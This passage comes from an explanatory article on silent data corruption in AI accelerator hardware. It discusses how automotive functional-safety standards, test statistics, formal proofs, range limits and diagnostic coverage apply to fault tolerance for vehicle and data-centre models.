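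The calculated rate may leave out much silent corruption. It excludes systematic faults, which by Texas Instruments' definition include those from inadequate manufacturing. It may therefore omit chips with factory defects that escaped testing, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that such defects are thought to cause most silent errors.

ByteDance's training jobs had about 530 silent-corruption incidents per billion GPU-hours, more than 50 times the ASIL D limit. But the limit applies only to failures that could endanger people, and most silent corruptions in a car would not affect its driving.

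### What the AI standards add

TR 5469 devotes only a short clause to AI hardware and refers readers to existing standards for lists of possible faults. It adds that deep networks have shown low vulnerability to transient faults and suggests estimating what fraction of hardware failures leave the system's behaviour safe. Engineers can estimate this fraction by corrupting individual weights to simulate faults in the chip.

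That fraction can mislead when the fault is permanent. Suppose a stuck wire changes the label of one photograph in 100. A car that processes ten photographs a second will get a wrong label every ten seconds on average, even though the network masks the fault 99% of the time. Corrupting single weights also imitates a damaged circuit poorly.

ISO's newer *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI, as well as systematic errors and the model's own shortcomings. It sets no detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because, ISO explains, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. Instead, developers have to build an assurance argument for each project, which is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

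Such an argument can easily assume that the hardware works. BSI, the British standards body, applied ISO/PAS 8800 to an example component that recognises traffic signs. The example concentrates on the model's shortcomings and assumes that risks from random hardware failures "are addressed elsewhere". This is reasonable if another team does address them, but the conclusion depends on that team's work. A 2024 draft of the specification from ISO has a similar emphasis. It lists the parts of ISO 26262 that it adapts for AI malfunctions, and the hardware part isn't among them.

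Both documents are due to get successors. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the planned first part of ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will turn TR 5469's general guidance into requirements. The comment period for a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed in April 2026. ISO has also registered projects for a multi-part ISO 8800 standard.

### Data-centre models

None of the car standards covers a chatbot in a data centre. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses how AI outside the vehicle can affect the vehicle's safety, but it doesn't cover how that AI is developed. ISO suggests using the document as a reference in fields that have no guidance of their own.

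Some of the methods carry over well. An operator can set separate targets for faults that its checks miss, test the checks for hidden faults, and count failures by how much harm they could do. The numerical limits carry over less well. At ten dangerous failures per billion hours, a single chip would have one about every 11,000 years, but a fleet of 100,000 chips would have one about every six weeks. A general-purpose model also has no short list of dangerous failures such as "the car does not brake", because the harm depends on what each user does with the answer.

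### What a test or a proof assumes

A test on examples can support only a statistical promise. If a network answers all 3,000 randomly chosen test questions correctly, the same calculation as for harmless bit flips gives 95% confidence that it gets no more than about one in 1,000 wrong. TR 5469 notes that such a figure is never a hard upper limit, and that it holds only if the test data are similar enough to the data the system receives in use.

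The figure also assumes that the deployed copy computes what the tested copy computed. If that isn't certain, the chance of a wrong answer in use is at most the sum of two chances:

chance that a healthy copy is wrong + chance that the hardware changes the answer

If these two chances are one in 1,000 and one in a million, the total chance is at most 0.1001%. But on the broken server described above, the second is about 50%, so the test result means little there.

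A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, but it makes the same assumption. In the road-sign example, the speed-limit score is 1 plus a neuron's activation value, and the neuron's two inputs have weights 0.5 and 1. Suppose "stop sign" scores 2.5 and neither input exceeds 0.9. The products are then at most 0.45 and 0.9, so the activation value is at most 1.35 and the speed-limit score is at most 2.35. This proves that the network will answer "stop sign" for all such inputs.

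The original inputs, 0.75 and 0.5, are well within the range, yet on the chip with the stuck wire, the speed-limit score is 3 and the network outputs "speed limit". The proof is correct for multiplication, but the damaged chip computes something else. Even a fault-free chip rounds its results, so a proof about exact numbers needs some margin for rounding. Proofs for real networks are also harder to obtain. TR 5469 describes scaling up proofs that small input changes can't alter a classification as a challenge, and considers a formal proof for a whole AI application hardly possible because the program is too large.

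Tests and proofs deal better with damage from training. Laskar and colleagues leave training faults out of their experiments because developers can check the finished model. If a fault changed a weight during training, the model they test includes the changed weight. A test can still miss the damage, as clear-weather photographs would in the snow example. A proof that uses the saved weights accounts for the damaged one on every input the proof covers.

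### What a stronger promise needs

To extend a promise to imperfect hardware, engineers first have to state a fault model, a simplified description of what can go wrong. For the road-sign network, the fault model might be that any calculation inside this one neuron can give any result. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui showed that no promise is then possible without a limit on the neuron's output.

A range limit makes a promise possible again. Suppose the program replaces any activation value above 1.4, and any NaN, with 1.4. The speed-limit score can then never exceed 2.4, so "stop sign" still has the highest score, at 2.5, whatever the damaged multiplier produces. This holds for both transient and permanent faults, as long as the range limit, the last layer and the stored weights outside the neuron are correct. However, the limit also replaces correct activation values above 1.4. In large networks,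 worst-case guarantees are usually too loose to be useful, so engineers mostly have to work with probabilities.

One of these is the detection rate, which safety engineers call diagnostic coverage. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines it as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. A rough estimate for a running model is then

undetected changed answers per hour = errors per hour × share that change an answer × share that the checks miss

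Suppose a chip makes one silent error per 1.1 million hours, 1% of these errors change an answer, and the checks miss 10% of all silent errors. An undetected changed answer then occurs once in 1.1 billion chip-hours, or about every 15 months on 100,000 chips. This calculation assumes that the checks are equally likely to miss an error whether or not it changes an answer. If the missed errors include all those that change answers, the interval shrinks to about six weeks.

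For permanent faults, it is hard even to say how often a program uses the damaged circuit. Omland and colleagues describe an accelerator with 512 small matrix units and a program that performs ten matrix multiplications, each on four units. If the chip always picks from the same group of 16 units and one of them is faulty, the program has a 94% chance of using it at least once. If the chip picks at random from all 512, the chance is less than 8%. Without knowing how the chip assigns work, engineers can give only a best case and a worst case.

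Detection protects users only if a safe reaction follows. TR 5469 describes switching to a simpler back-up system without AI, turning the power off, or keeping the AI's outputs within limits known to be safe. The system must still be able to reach a safe state when the alarm comes, which is difficult for a car at high speed. The monitor must also be independent enough of the AI it checks.

Safe limits are easier to define for a car's speed than for a chatbot's text. But a chatbot's reply can usually wait, so the service can repeat a suspicious request on another chip or return an error message. An agent that makes payments can rely on this less, because repeating the calculation after a payment doesn't bring the money back. For actions that can't be undone, the check has to finish before the agent acts.
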